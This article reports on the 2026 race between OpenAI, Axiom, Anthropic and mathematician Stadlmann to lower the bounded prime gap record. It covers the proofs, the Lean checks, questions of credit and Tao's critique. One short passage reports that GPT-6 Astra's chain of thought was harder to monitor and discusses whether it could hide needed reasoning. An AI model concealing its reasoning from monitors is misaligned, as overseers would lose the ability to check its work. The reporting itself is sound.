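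According to MathWorld, nobody had reported an independent verification of either complete bound by 7 September, and both Lean proofs relied on outside assumptions. Two other September results, Hanxin Zhang's proof of 240 and Kintali's proof of 236, had narrower checks. They came with exact-arithmetic programs for the finite calculations, but no checker covered the analytic arguments.

Leaving numerical work outside Lean is accepted practice. In a February discussion of a Lean project on prime numbers, Tao explained that some of its proofs would assume that published tables are accurate (Tao and Buzzard 2026). He had asked for a check of the prime gap tables up to 30 but did not expect such checks to reach 10^18. In a discussion with Commelin, Buzzard and Mehta (2026) a few days later, another participant was happy to trust rigorous interval-arithmetic code for inputs of this kind.

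Lean can do some of this work itself. According to its Reservoir page, the *LeanCert* library produces Lean proofs of interval bounds, including bounds on integrals. Using it for 186 would require reproducing a calculation with 98,304 steps in the total size and 97 pieces in the error bound. If that proved feasible, the two exponential-sum bounds would be the only assumptions left.

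## How the AI systems were used

Lean can verify a proof without any record of who found it, so the only evidence of how people and AI systems divided the work is what the participants have said. Weijie Su described OpenAI's work in some detail in an interview, and Axiom described its own in the introduction to its paper. The only remark from a participant about Anthropic's 188 came from Su, who works for a competitor.

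### Su's account of the work at OpenAI

Su is an OpenAI researcher and a professor of statistics and data science at the Wharton School. He told Han that he had learned some basic analytic number theory and could follow the general approach to prime gaps, but that it was not his field. When an internal version of GPT-6 Astra became available, he chose the problem to test what the model could do.

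He started on 15 August. The model first lowered the bound from 246 to 240, reached 188 fairly quickly, and got to 186 after further exploration. Su says the team had verified the proof and finished the paper before Stadlmann posted hers on 31 August. OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August, so by his account the project took about 16 days.

One piece of outside evidence supports this timeline. On 22 August, theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that an AI company had lowered the bound "significantly" and was saving the news for a product launch. The post names neither the company nor the new bound. But few people would call 240 a significant improvement on 246, so OpenAI may already have had a bound close to 188 a week after Su began.

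Su described his role as auxiliary. He said that he gave the model only simple prompts, and that it came up with the ideas for lowering the bound below 246 and carried out the numerical verification by itself. He said that finding something new within the existing framework was beyond his expertise. People did more of the work on the formal check. After the model produced a proof, Su and his colleagues worked on verifying its main result in Lean.

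Su singled out Proposition 2.3, which lets the prime factors of two divisor products compensate for each other. Polymath8a had defined triple dense divisibility in 2014, and *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* cites that definition, so Su went too far in calling it a completely new condition supplied by the AI. The new part is the pair of separate conditions that guarantee triple dense divisibility.

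Su thought the model's ability to keep alternating between deriving, programming, calculating and checking mattered as much as any single idea. He considered this process close to how researchers form and revise an idea. He also said that AI is strongest on problems with clear definitions and reliable feedback. The sieve provides both. Each change to the support or to the function F gives a new value of kJ/I, and the model can immediately check whether that value is closer to 1.

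Su gave no reason why the step from 188 to 186 took the most work. That step goes from 41 shifts to 40, which lowers Polymath8b's upper limit on kJ/I by about 0.006 at OpenAI's cutoff. Going from 44 to 43 lowers the limit by about the same amount but improves the bound five times as much, from 210 to 200. The last step may have been hard because it lowered the limit this much when little room remained.

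### The shortcut that failed

Alongside the proof, OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. On 4 September, Phoenix carried a summary of it by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan. The link with the summary leads to a different OpenAI result, *Improved Long Gaps Between Primes*, which concerns unusually large gaps. But the reasoning described in the summary involves tuples and a search with 41 shifts, so it must come from the work on short gaps.

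According to the summary, GPT-6 Astra first tried to avoid the difficult analytic number theory by working with sparse sets of whole numbers. It then found a counterexample showing that a purely qualitative statement about tuples could not produce closer pairs of primes.

Phoenix doesn't give the counterexample, but it is easy to construct one that fits. It shows that applying DHL[50,2] to many admissible 50-tuples at once and combining the results can't give a bound below 246. The counterexample replaces the primes with an artificial set. For every even number D from 246 upwards, this set contains infinitely many pairs n and n + D, with enormous distances between one pair and the next. The smallest and largest members of an admissible 50-tuple always differ by an even number of at least 246, so infinitely many shifts of the tuple contain both members of some pair. The artificial set therefore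 satisfies the same statement as the primes, yet no two of its members are closer than 246. Improving the bound requires more information about primes.

Calling this "lazy" is misleading, because a mathematician would also check for an easier route before starting a long calculation. Nothing in the summary suggests that the model tried to pass off a false proof.

The model also identified a potential problem with rounding. An eigenvector can look very accurate even though the matrix is wrong, because a small residual shows only that the vector nearly solves the problem the computer was given. If the matrix entries contain errors, that is the wrong problem. Phoenix reports that the model then switched from approximate calculation to exact fractions. The published check also uses interval arithmetic, so either the switch did not last or the summary simplifies it.

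The summary's account of the stalled search with 41 shifts is easier to compare with the finished proof. According to the summary, the model responded by treating the two sides of the factorisation condition unequally and tracking the largest prime factors more closely. Both features appear in the published argument, so the summary more likely describes real stages of the work.

### What OpenAI left out

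The launch announcement gives no prompt, run time, number of agents or cost for the bound of 186. On 1 August, OpenAI had published ten earlier results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version of Astra and said each had cost less than $2,000. As Willison (2026) pointed out, the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The figure is also a poor guide to the cost of the 186 bound, because it covers different problems and the last step alone seems to have taken Su's model longer than everything before it.

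OpenAI's documents differ slightly on how much credit the model deserves. The paper's abstract attributes the proof to GPT-6 Astra without qualification, while OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that Astra "helped establish" the bound. The weaker wording could refer to the Lean work or to help that Su did not mention, or it could have no particular significance.

The paper lists only the company as its author, so it is unclear who wrote the text. It is also unclear who wrote the Lean code. Phoenix says that GPT-6 wrote tens of thousands of lines of it, while Su refers to work that he and his colleagues did. Both can be true if the staff directed the model and checked its output.

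### AxiomProver and the bound of 212

Phoenix reports that Axiom credited AxiomProver with lowering the bound to 212. In the paper's introduction, however, Charton and colleagues write that they optimised Stadlmann's method after extensive numerical experiments on a distributed computing cluster. They attribute the analytic ideas to her and list three parts of her argument that they sharpened. The introduction does not mention AxiomProver or any other AI system.

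The paper's list of nine authors does not show who did what. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom routinely pairs its system's proofs with articles written by people. Researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language. The system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, a separate checker verifies each step, and mathematicians then write an explanation. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician and one of the nine authors, told Axios that the system had in some cases produced a complete proof of an open problem on its own in about 24 hours.

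The bound of 212 was probably not produced that way. A complete Lean proof would have to include the equidistribution estimates and the variational inequality, but the certificate released with the draft assumes both. It seems more likely that Axiom used the same method as for 246 a few weeks earlier, when people set out the argument and AxiomProver turned it into Lean. AxiomProver therefore most likely wrote some or all of the Lean certificate for 212. Searching for good parameters and for the 846 coefficients of F is a numerical task that does not need a theorem prover.

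Aanegola and colleagues had the expertise to do the rest of the work. Their project page for the 246 bound lists five of the nine authors as mathematical contributors, two of whom are also listed as engineers. It lists two more authors as engineers and Letong Hong as a principal investigator.

The draft appeared three days after Stadlmann's preprint, and it restates and proves five estimates whose original proofs fill more than 50 pages. Given that speed, AI may have done some of the drafting or checking. Phoenix quotes the Axiom team as saying, of this result, that the distance between a human dream and a mathematical proof can shrink from a lifetime to a few hours. That suggests a larger role for AI than the introduction does, but it is a slogan and doesn't specify what the AI did.

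The introduction deserves more weight than the other description. Axiom builds AI systems and has a commercial reason to credit AxiomProver, but the introduction credits Stadlmann, the authors' own work and a computing cluster.

### Anthropic's practice on another problem

In the remark about 188, Su gave the bound and its place in the day's announcements but did not say how Anthropic's model found the proof. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have described the work.

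Anthropic gave more detail about a result it published on 10 August. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) quotes a staff member's prompt to an unreleased research version of Claude: "Take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proved lower limit on the share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

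Two mathematicians at the company then validated Claude's paper and wrote a shorter note for experts. Claude also produced a formal proof in Lean. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, looked at the paper at short notice. Goldston is one of the three mathematicians whose method underlies all the recent prime gap bounds.

In that case, a staff member chose a famous problem, the model found a more modest result that nobody had asked for, and people checked it afterwards. Anthropic may have reached 188 in a similar way, but one example from another problem is weak evidence.

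### How the accounts compare

| | OpenAI, 186 | Axiom, 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Su | the authors |
| Choice of approach | GPT-6 Astra, within the existing sieve, on Su's account | the authors, following Stadlmann |
| New steps | GPT-6 Astra, on Su's account | the authors, on their own account |
| Numerical optimisation | GPT-6 Astra, on Su's account | the authors, on a computing cluster |
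| Lean proof | GPT-6 Astra with Su and his colleagues | probably AxiomProver |
| Paper | no named authors | nine named authors |

A column for Anthropic would contain only the fact that someone there, or a model, proved 188.

The OpenAI column relies almost entirely on the account of Su, an employee who spoke to a journalist five days after the company launched the model. Su had a reason to play down his own part, since a smaller role for him makes the product look better. Still, he did not oversell the result, telling Han that 186 was not a major mathematical breakthrough, that the Lean proof relied on outside assumptions, and that the record would not last. It is also plausible that Su, a statistician, did not devise Proposition 2.3. It is harder to judge whether a number theorist at OpenAI contributed, because Su mentioned his colleagues only in connection with Lean.

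The most important missing document is the prompt. "Improve the bound of 246" and "Use dense divisibility to enlarge the support" are both simple prompts, and Su's description fits either. The second would have given the model the direction that Polymath8b suggested in 2014 and left it to work out how to follow it. If Su used something like the second prompt, he chose the approach, not the model, and the table's second row is wrong.

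Axiom published a better record for *Almost all primes are partially regular*, a result on a different topic. It released the problem statement it had given AxiomProver, along with the system's Lean translation and proof. Axiom also mentions in the accompanying notes that staff gave the system extra tools in some experiments, one of which led to a further result. Files like these let readers separate what people supplied from what the system added.

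An abridged chain of thought is less useful for this purpose because the company decides what to cut, and it could easily remove the failed attempts and staff hints that readers would most want to see. Even the full text might have gaps. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. This matters less for a proof of this length, since Astra still seemed to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

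The best evidence from outside OpenAI is the bound of 182, which Sharifi credits to GPT-6 Astra and dates to the day after the launch. It makes Su's account more believable, because someone who doesn't work for the company also used the model to get a new prime gap bound. But the proof of 186 was already public by then, and the proof of 182 follows the same plan. So the bound of 182 is better evidence that Astra can extend such a proof than that it found the original plan from simple prompts.

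## How much each result owed to Stadlmann

Axiom's proof of 212 builds on two of Stadlmann's papers. *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes* (Advances in Mathematics, 2025) proves an equidistribution estimate and constructs a minorant, and her preprint of 31 August 2026 proves the bound of 240. OpenAI's proof of 186 relies on the 2025 paper but probably not on the August preprint.

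### What the 2025 paper supplied

The 2025 paper had been public for almost three years when Su began his project. Stadlmann's University of Oxford student profile dates the paper to September 2023.

The paper is about clusters of m + 1 primes, for which the best general bounds grow like e^(cm). The constant c is roughly 2/θ, where θ is the level of distribution, so estimates that reach further past √x give a smaller c.

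| Source | c | Level 2/c |
|---|---|---|
| Maynard, using only Bombieri–Vinogradov | 4 | 0.5000 |
| Polymath8b, using Polymath8a's estimates | 3.822 | 0.5233 |
| Baker and Irving | 3.815 | 0.5242 |
| Stadlmann's 2025 paper | 3.8075 | 0.5253 |

The last two levels apply to minorants. For the primes themselves, Stadlmann's estimate reaches x^0.525, compared with x^0.5233 for Polymath8a's.

OpenAI's proof uses both the estimate and the minorant. According to *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*, Stadlmann also indicated in the 2025 paper how to adapt the estimate from smooth moduli to triply densely divisible ones. The minorant refines an earlier one by Baker and Irving.

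By a rough calculation, OpenAI's proof would probably have failed with only Polymath8a's estimate. The moduli from AB could then go no higher than x^0.5233. If B stayed the same, the cutoff for A would fall from x^0.2743 to x^0.2734, and Polymath8b's upper limit on kJ/I for 40 shifts would fall from 1.0378 to 1.0345. That loss of 0.0033 is more than 100 times OpenAI's final margin. With 41 shifts the limit would be 1.0408, which might have been enough for a bound of 188.

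The calculation probably understates Stadlmann's contribution, because it ignores the minorant and because Polymath8a's estimate requires a fourth order of dense divisibility, which would shrink the support. Her 2025 paper was therefore probably worth at least one shift to OpenAI.

### What Axiom took from the August preprint

Charton and colleagues write of their bound of 212, "The analytic ideas behind Theorem 1.1 originated from Stadlmann." They call the region on which their function F is defined the "Stadlmann support". Their main sieve proposition and their definitions of the sieve weight and the key integrals follow hers almost word for word. An appendix states, for each of her statements, whether they reused it unchanged, specialised it or strengthened it.

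They describe three refinements of their own:

- They keep the exact range that each estimate requires for each divisor. For the estimate from Stadlmann's 2025 paper, this means three separate ranges instead of one simpler but stricter condition.
- They check these conditions for every possible combination of large factors, while Stadlmann checked a worst case. A worst case can combine features that no single modulus has, so it can rule out a support that would work.
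- They give a full argument for moduli close to √x, which they divide into four size ranges.

The first two allow a better choice of support. The third makes the proof more complete but does not lower the bound.

Axiom lowered Stadlmann's threshold δ from 0.028 to 0.0164. It also replaced her caps of 0.15 and 0.17 with ten caps ranging from about 0.155 to 0.216 on the same scale. Stadlmann had not yet released her code, and Axiom evaluated the integrals by a different method.

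Kowal cites unnamed mathematicians who consider 212 close to what Stadlmann could have reached with more time and computing power. This is plausible, because Axiom removed four more shifts without raising the degree of the polynomials. But the result took more than computing time, since Axiom's people also had to work out less wasteful conditions on the divisors.

### The inputs side by side

| | 240 | 212 | 186 | 182 |
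|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Stadlmann's caps on large coordinates | her design with new parameters | new conditions on prime factors | design of the 186 proof with new cutoffs |
| Estimates above √x | three from Polymath8a, one from Baker and Irving, one from her 2025 paper, all relaxed | the same five, sharpened | Polymath8a's and her 2025 estimate, for densely divisible moduli | as for 186, with a new estimate for larger moduli |
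| Minorant | not needed | not used | from her 2025 paper | new, but of a similar kind |
| Function F | symmetric polynomials of degree up to 21 | symmetric polynomials of degree up to 21 | step function | combination of 726 functions |
| Numerical method | exact recursions and matrix products | exact integrals over simplices | interval arithmetic, 98,304 steps | 393,216 steps |

Stadlmann's proof of 240 uses only an estimate from her 2025 paper. OpenAI also used that paper's minorant, which suggests that its model took its tools directly from the 2025 paper and did not copy the selection in her August preprint.

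### Does the proof of 186 build on the proof of 240?

OpenAI describes Stadlmann's proof of 240 as "independent concurrent work". Some readers assumed on the day of OpenAI's release that its proof built directly on her new method, a reasonable guess because she had published the method three days earlier and OpenAI's paper cites her repeatedly.

Stadlmann relaxed the published estimates to handle moduli above √x that need not be densely divisible. OpenAI's proof requires every modulus above √x to be densely divisible, so it does not need the relaxed versions.

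As a result, OpenAI's conditions exclude some moduli that hers allow, such as the earlier example with prime factors near x^0.25 and x^0.15 and a smooth factor near x^0.103.

Conversely, Stadlmann's support for 240 excludes a divisor near x^0.16 that is a product of eight primes near x^0.02, because no coordinate may exceed 0.15. OpenAI's conditions depend on the sizes of the prime factors, so they can admit this divisor if the other divisors supply enough small primes.

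Both proofs use the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem for moduli below √x and restrict the factors only where moduli can be larger. This combination is the main idea of the August preprint, so the resemblance is the best evidence that OpenAI's model used the preprint. But it is also an obvious step for anyone who has both kinds of estimate, because the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem holds regardless of how a modulus factors.

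The rest of the plan also had an older public source, Polymath8b's 2014 suggestion to enlarge the support through dense divisibility. Someone starting from that suggestion could have reached OpenAI's approach without seeing the August preprint, by combining Polymath8a's estimates, Stadlmann's 2025 paper, and Sarajian and Weingartner's test for dense divisibility.

The three days between the preprint and OpenAI's release do not establish whether OpenAI's result was independent. Axiom produced its draft in that time, and Sharifi's manuscript on 182 is dated the day after OpenAI's launch. A capable model might have had time to read the preprint and find a different proof. The case for independence therefore depends on how much the methods differ and on what happened before 31 August.

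### The dates before the release

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Stadlmann posts the paper that appears in a journal in 2025 | public record |
| Months before August 2026 | Stadlmann has a first proof of a bound below 246 | second-hand report |
| 15 August 2026 | Su starts work, and the model reaches 240 | Su's word |
| Later in August | The model reaches 188 and then 186 | Su's word |
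| 22 August | A rumour says that an AI company has a much lower bound | public post, unnamed source |
| 30 August | Date on OpenAI's paper | printed by OpenAI, made public on 3 September |
| 31 August | Stadlmann posts her proof of 240 | public record |
| 3 September | Axiom releases 212, then OpenAI releases 186 | public record |

The early part of OpenAI's timeline comes from Su's interview with 韩. According to that interview, the model first reached 240, the same bound as Stadlmann's. Any method that removes exactly one shift gives that number, so the match does not by itself establish that the model relied on Stadlmann's work.

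The best outside support for Su's account is the rumour that theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on 22 August, nine days before the August preprint appeared. If OpenAI had first obtained its bound from that preprint, the bound would not explain the rumour.

The 30 August date on OpenAI's paper is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI chose it and nobody outside the company is known to have seen the paper before 3 September. The paper also mentions Stadlmann's bound of 240, which she published on 31 August. Either OpenAI added the reference later without changing the date, or it had heard about her result before she published it.

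OpenAI's reference list cites Stadlmann's preprint as "forthcoming", which suggests that the company had heard of her work before she posted it, though Su did not mention this. The preprint had been online for three days when OpenAI released its result, so the entry probably dates from before 31 August. Knowing the title and the bound would not have given OpenAI her proof, and no evidence has emerged that anyone there saw a draft.

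The proof of 186 was probably independent of the August preprint. The methods differ where copying would be easiest to see, and the rumour makes it likely that OpenAI had a large improvement before the preprint appeared. However, nobody outside OpenAI can date the particular argument that gives 186. An early draft or the model's full, time-stamped working could show when it was found.

### Why Stadlmann posted when she did

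The only known statement about timing in Stadlmann's own words is a remark in the introduction to her preprint about "limited resources and limited time." She does not mention OpenAI or any other competitor there. "Limited time" could refer to a race, but she describes computations that took days, so it could also mean computing time.

Secondary accounts give more detail. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* that Stadlmann had worked on the problem for two years without using AI for the mathematics, code or writing. Citing Wikipedia, 梦晨 writes that she had a first proof months earlier and was working on a stronger result when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish. She then posted the version she had, acknowledging that she couldn't compete with a company's computing power. Kowal also reports that news of OpenAI's possible work was one reason Stadlmann posted when she did.

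These accounts may not be independent, and 梦晨's article makes mistakes about the other results. It gives Axiom's bound as 220, which is not a possible value of H(k), and Anthropic's as 260, which would not have improved on 246. Its account of Stadlmann's reasons could still be accurate, but it needs better support than a Wikipedia entry.

Several details are consistent with Stadlmann having hurried the release. The rumour was public nine days before she posted. Her main theorem has H_m where it should have H_1, her introduction and a later section give different degrees for the polynomials, and the code was not ready. Preprints often contain slips like these, so her reasons can't be inferred from them. theHigherGeometer also suggested that the rumour might have made the release urgent.

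OpenAI's work probably influenced when Stadlmann posted her preprint, although the preprint does not confirm this. If so, her proof would be no less independent, but OpenAI's work would also have helped bring about Axiom's 212, because Axiom needed her preprint and might otherwise have had to wait for it.

### Anthropic's 188 and the manuscript on 182

Nobody can tell what work Anthropic's bound of 188 drew on without a proof or a description of the method. Su dates the announcement to three days after Stadlmann's preprint, so Anthropic's model could have used her method, as Axiom did. It could also have relied only on older work, as Su says OpenAI's model did when it reached the same bound in August.

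Unnamed mathematicians think 212 is close to the limit of Stadlmann's August method. If they are right, a proof of 188 would have needed something more, because it uses four fewer shifts. Anthropic could still have started from Stadlmann's preprint and added new ideas. 梦晨 names Claude Opus 5.1 as Anthropic's model but gives the wrong bound beside the name, so this is hard to rely on.

The proof of 182 follows the design of OpenAI's proof, so it also depends on Stadlmann's 2025 estimate. Its minorant is new but has the same lower bound, −24, that she gives for the minorant in her August preprint.

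OpenAI's proof bounds the negative part of the 2025 minorant by 12/5 for each suitable pair of prime factors, and five primes form ten pairs, which again gives 24. The number therefore seems to come from the older construction, so the match does not show that the manuscript used the preprint.

### How much each result depended on her work

The grades below measure how far each proof uses Stadlmann's mathematics, whether or not its authors or model knew of her other work.

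| Bound | Dependence on her 2025 paper | Dependence on her August preprint | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | high: it supplies one of the five estimates | very high: the support, the relaxed estimates and the way of factoring moduli come from it | high, because Axiom states it and the text confirms it |
| 186 | high: it supplies the estimate for the largest moduli and the minorant | probably none | high for the 2025 paper, moderate for the preprint |
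| 182 | high, mostly by way of the 186 proof | no clear sign of any | moderate |
| 188 | unknown | unknown | no proof or description of the method is available |

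## How mathematicians judged the race

Most of the criticism after 3 September was about how the companies had behaved, not whether their bounds were correct. It began before OpenAI had announced anything.

### Did OpenAI hold the result back?

The rumour that theHigherGeometer passed on in August came with an allegation that the company was waiting for the moment of "maximum marketing impact", perhaps the release of a new model. theHigherGeometer disliked science by press release for the sake of income or a share price, and would have found waiting for a journal's embargo more acceptable, though mathematicians seldom publish in journals that have one. theHigherGeometer did concede that while anyone can post a counterexample in a single message, a new prime gap bound needs a proof.

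OpenAI's best defence is that it needed time to write and check that proof. Su did not address the charge when he spoke to Han, but his dates are a partial reply. On 22 August, when the rumour was already public, he had been at work for only a week. Verifying the proof and writing a 38-page paper also took time, so OpenAI may not yet have had a finished proof of 186 to hold back.

The defence explains OpenAI's delay only until the end of August. Su says the verification and the paper were complete before Stadlmann posted on 31 August, but OpenAI published on 3 September, the day it launched GPT-6 Astra. The launch is the obvious explanation for the last few days of delay.

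Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, disagreed about the timing of OpenAI's release. One thought it proved the rumour exactly right. Another thought OpenAI had rushed, because its 186 appeared an hour or two after Axiom's 212. The repository showed small signs of haste. The formulas on its front page were not properly formatted, and it included a note reading "No independent human semantic review", meaning that no independent person had checked whether the formal statements express the intended mathematics. Both commenters could be right, since OpenAI may have saved the result for the launch and then moved the announcement forward by a few hours when Axiom published.

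Mathematical customs differ on whether a wait of a few days counts as withholding. Stadlmann reportedly had a first proof for months while she worked on a stronger one, which is ordinary practice. The members of Polymath shared improvements as they found them, and by that standard OpenAI was withholding results from the day its model reached 240. The delay may have helped Stadlmann, because her 240 would never have been the record if OpenAI had posted 188 in mid-August.

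### Tao's comparison with 2013

Terence Tao called the contest an "unedifying spectacle" in a post that theHigherGeometer linked to, and agreed with, on 3 September. Within three days Tao had written a longer argument, which starts with an earlier race for the same record. 梦晨 retells the argument in detail.

When Zhang proved the first finite bound in 2013, he drew on work by Bombieri, Friedlander and Iwaniec that had gone out of fashion. Other mathematicians then hurried to announce smaller bounds. Tao now sees that rush as an early sign of the benchmark culture of AI companies, because the time pressure led authors to explain and check their work less thoroughly. On 4 June 2013 he proposed the first Polymath project on prime gaps to turn the competition into a collaboration.

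The collaboration also lowered the bound, but Tao values it for its methods. The second round developed efficient methods for the numerical optimisation and the enlarged support that every later record uses. Maynard's sieve spread much further. Analytic number theorists apply it to other problems, and lecturers teach it in advanced courses.

Tao then imagines that AI companies like today's had existed in 2005, when Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım announced their method. Within a month, several companies spend millions of dollars on computing and bring the bound down to the low hundreds. Progress stalls and the companies move on to another benchmark. Mathematicians also leave the problem, because it now seems to need enormous computing power. Nobody writes the arguments up properly, so they never reach journals, textbooks or classrooms.

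Around 2010, in this story, one of the few remaining specialists extracts the equivalent of Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of AI output. The specialist keeps it secret, because publishing any new idea would set off another rush. By 2012 the specialist has failed to prove the full twin prime conjecture, even with the latest AI, and given up without publishing the partial results. In 2013 Maynard is working on something else and Zhang still works in a sandwich shop. (The real Zhang had left such jobs long before 2013 and was teaching at the University of New Hampshire.) For 2026, Tao wrote only question marks.

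### The argument behind the story

Without the invented history, the argument has four premises:

1. The search for smaller bounds was valuable mainly because of the methods people developed along the way.
2. A method benefits mathematics only after people have understood it, explained it and taught it to others.
3. A company that wants a record can get one without doing any of that.
4. Once a company has the record, mathematicians have less reason to work on the problem, and those who stay have a reason to keep their ideas secret.

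A company can therefore lower the bound and still leave mathematics worse off. Tao connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure may not advance the goals it was supposed to track.

The history of Maynard's sieve is good evidence for the value of methods. The sieve has had many uses, while few mathematicians need to know that the bound is 246 and not 600. In Tao's story, AI output contains the idea years before Maynard found it, but nobody explains it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that companies will not explain such ideas.

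The events of September only partly support that premise. Anthropic's bound of 188 fits it well, since no paper or description of the method is known, but Axiom and OpenAI both published papers. A number theorist can follow the short argument for Proposition 2.3, the main new step in OpenAI's proof. By October, another preprint had used methods from the proof of 186 to improve a bound for three primes.

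Earlier explanations helped OpenAI's model a great deal. Its paper is readable partly because it uses a sieve that Maynard and Polymath had already described carefully. A proof that started from the 2005 method and had to invent everything developed since could have been much harder to understand. The companies also took up the problem after the period in which, according to Tao, mathematicians had learned the most from it.

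The premise about secrecy is harder to test after three months. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's more general worry that even a rumour about someone's research can now trigger a huge AI effort to finish it first. With prime gaps, the rumour was about a company, and it reportedly made a mathematician publish sooner. Later events fit Tao's worry better. Stadlmann shared a method that she said could go further, and Axiom used it to beat her bound three days later. This gives the next person with such a method a reason to keep it private until they have taken it as far as they can.

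The comparison with 2013 also shows that Tao cannot be objecting to every race for a smaller number. Polymath had a numerical target too, which helped many people work on the same problem. Unlike the AI companies, its participants worked in public and tried to understand each other's steps.

According to 梦晨, Tao says that AI need not have these effects. He blames deliberate choices: making no effort to produce human understanding, not working with specialists, not submitting papers for peer review, and using AI only to reach a number. He considered this fairly harmless in 2025, when AI systems could not yet solve whole problems alone. On 11 September, he and 24 other Fields medallists made the case more generally in a declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

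The complaint about specialists has some force against OpenAI's bound of 186, because Su is a statistician and named no number theorist who took part. It is weaker against Axiom, whose authors included number theorists. The complaint about peer review came only days after the announcements, when it was too early to know what either company would submit.

### How important is the bound of 186?

The Chinese press was enthusiastic. The article that Phoenix carried on 4 September called the result worthy of a Fields Medal and quoted Ken Ono, who described the previous day as the craziest in the history of number theory. Phoenix introduced Ono as a professor at the University of Virginia, but he is also the founding mathematician of Axiom, which had announced a record that morning. Su also wrote excitedly of witnessing the birth of a new age of intelligence.

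Su was more restrained in his interview with Han a few days later. He said that Zhang's bound of 70,000,000 remains the most influential advance on this problem because it was the first fixed bound. He considered the bound of 186 a substantive technical advance, but not a major breakthrough. The proof keeps the existing sieve but makes fuller use of how the moduli factor. It makes no progress on the fundamental obstacle to the twin prime conjecture.

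He added that number theorists should make the final judgment on the technical details. His forecast that others would soon beat the bound of 186 was safe, since Sharifi had already dated the manuscript on 182 to 4 September.

Su's judgement describes the mathematics more accurately than the headlines do. Proposition 2.3 is a new idea, but it improves one part of a known method.

Phoenix also contrasted the 12 years people took to get from 246 to 240 with the three days AI took to get from 240 to 186. The three days are only the interval between two publication dates. Su's model had started from 246 in mid-August and relied on Stadlmann's earlier work.

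Some Hacker News commenters thought the result had no value for people. One said that no mathematician will ever read the Lean proof, which is about 10 megabytes long. Another compared it with Paolo Ruffini's 500-page argument of 1799 that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later gave a much shorter proof, and the theory he created for it was more important than the theorem itself.

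Others replied that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is even longer, and that future Lean proofs can build on a theorem even if nobody reads its code. Those who complain about length also overlook the paper, which is meant for people to read, while the Lean file is meant for a computer to check. Readers may learn some number theory from Proposition 2.3. The comparison with Ruffini is more apt for the final numerical step, because nobody will learn much number theory from 98,304 steps of interval arithmetic.

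Neither Su nor Tao thinks that lowering the bound to 186 brings the twin prime conjecture within reach. They differ in what they count as the achievement, with Su stressing what the model could do and Tao asking what mathematicians gained from it.

### Competing without a company's computers

*A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) presents the episode as another controversy centred on OpenAI. Kowal reports that many mathematicians accept AI as a tool for searching the literature, ruling out wrong directions and helping to build proofs, but worry about how it changes the rules of competition and cooperation.

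Stadlmann's preprint is the best source for her view of the situation. In it, she wrote that "due to time limitations, this paper only proves the minimal possible improvement". The remark that she could not compete with a company's computing power comes only from second-hand accounts.

James Maynard, Stadlmann's supervisor, praised her skill with computational methods and considered it key to the result, according to 梦晨. Tao called her work an excellent effort in the spirit of the original Polymath8b arguments, and pointed out that she had worked alone, using conventional numerical methods. These comments also help to explain why she was easy to overtake. She had made a very hard computation possible on limited equipment, and once she had published the method, a company could put more people and computers on it.

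Stadlmann kept the credit for her ideas but lost the chance to publish the follow-up work. If the mathematicians Kowal cites are right that she could have reached about 212 herself, she might have lowered the record by 34 instead of 6. OpenAI would still have beaten that bound, but her result would have shown much more of what her method could do.

Researchers without a large company's resources could also compete. One Hacker News commenter wondered how a lab as small as Axiom could keep up with OpenAI. It could largely because it had Stadlmann's method. Sharifi went below 186 by prompting a model that OpenAI had just released. That is encouraging for researchers outside the companies, but it makes them dependent on which models the companies release and when. Lewulis's work on larger clusters of primes is encouraging for a different reason, because it reduced the need for computing power.

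### Announcing insights instead of solutions

Tao ended by proposing, as 梦晨 also reports, that all AI companies try to be the first to announce new mathematical insights rather than solutions to open problems. For prime gaps, OpenAI could have led with Proposition 2.3 and explained what it adds to the sieve, using the bound of 186 as an example.

Insights are hard to rank. Anyone can see that 186 is lower than 212, but mathematicians learned how valuable Maynard's sieve was only after years of using it on other problems. A company launching a model wants a result that people can compare on the same day.

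Stadlmann had already done roughly what Tao recommends by publishing a new method with only a small improvement in the bound. Axiom then made the larger improvement. Tao's proposal would protect people in her position only if companies also gave whoever had an insight some time to develop it, or offered to develop it with them. Tao's example of good practice, the solution of an Erdős problem, was such a collaboration.

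No company is known to have replied to the proposal. The closest response is Su's remark to Han that people should put more effort into choosing problems, building models and verifying results as AI gets better at derivations and calculations. That would give mathematicians plenty to do, but it leaves open who would turn an AI system's proof into something they can learn from.
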